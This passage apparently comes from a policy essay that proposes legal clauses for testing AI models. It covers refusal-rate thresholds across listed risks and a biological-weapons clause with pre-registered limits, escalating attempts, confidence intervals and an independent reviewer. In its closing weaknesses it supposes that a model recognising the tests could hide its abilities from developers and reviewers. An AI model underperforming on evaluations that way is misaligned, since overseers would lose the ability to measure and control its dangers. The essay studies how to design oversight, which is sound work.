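5. The model must also answer at least 95 percent of a separate set of harmless questions on related subjects. A change of subject counts as a refusal.
6. Two people who don't know which company made the model judge each answer, and a third decides if they disagree.

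With 31 risks, the test has 3,100 questions. A model with a true rate of 89 percent passes it at most about 4 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a single test of 1,000 questions. If a provider made five trivial changes to get five attempts, its chance of passing would rise to about 18 percent, so the testing body has to be strict about which changes count as material.

The work is manageable. If each judgement takes two minutes, two people who each judge all 3,100 answers need about 207 hours in total, or roughly five working weeks for one person. The harmless questions and any disagreements would take additional time.

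A minimum of 80 percent is too low for some risks, such as instructions for suicide. For these, the testing body could ask 1,000 questions and allow at most ten bad answers. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would pass about 99 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 2 percent would pass only about 1 percent of the time.

This clause would still miss very rare failures, any harm not on the list, and problems that appear only after hours of conversation. It would also miss most jailbreaks unless the testing body included them. The judges could share a bias about what counts as defamation. Providers may also refuse to hand over a model for fear of theft. The testing body would then have to use the provider's computers and replace the questions after each test.

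### A clause for help with biological weapons

Here the developer proposes the limit, but it cannot be the only judge of whether the limit is low enough:

1. Before final testing, the developer gives the regulator its attack scenarios, tests, limit and safety margin, with reasons. It may not relax any of them for that model after seeing a result.
2. Evaluators use the version with the fewest safeguards and the tools that attackers in the scenario could obtain. On automated tasks, they keep doubling the number of attempts until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the score.
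3. The developer compares its limit, less the margin, with the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.
4. A reviewer chosen by the regulator repeats some of the tests and judges whether the limit is low enough.
5. The developer may not release the model, or use it for anything except safety work, until the reviewer confirms that the limit is adequate and that the model, or the model with safeguards the reviewer has tested, stays within it.
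6. Whatever the test results, the developer may not release a model that it knows, or should know, poses an unreasonable risk.

Item 1 creates a record before anyone knows the test score. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without records made at the time, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. A developer can still tighten its limit if early results are worrying.

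Item 2 would have changed the result in the invented hacking example, where the score rose from 48 tasks with five attempts to 53 with ten and 54 with twenty. The evaluators would have had to continue to twenty attempts because going from five to ten added more than two points.

Item 3 gives the developer a reason to run larger studies. Suppose it asks 40 novices to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and another 40 to do so with only the internet. The success rates are 30 and 20 percent, so the model seems to add 10 points. The standard error of that difference is

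√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 0.096

The 95 percent interval extends about 19 points on either side of the average of about 10, so its upper end is about 29. If the limit minus the margin is 25 points, the model fails. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end falls to about 19 points and the model passes. A rule based on the average would have passed the model both times, so the developer would have had no reason to pay for the larger study.

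Item 6 restores the kind of outcome standard that California and New York dropped. It would matter if a new danger appeared between testing and release, or if everyone had overlooked an obvious one.

The clause's biggest weakness is that nobody knows how many lives a limit of 25 points puts at risk, and a reviewer's approval doesn't change that. The few people qualified to review such tests may also share the developer's blind spots. A model that recognised the tests could hide its abilities from both the developer and the reviewers. The clause would also do nothing about a similarly capable model that a developer in another country put online for anyone to download.
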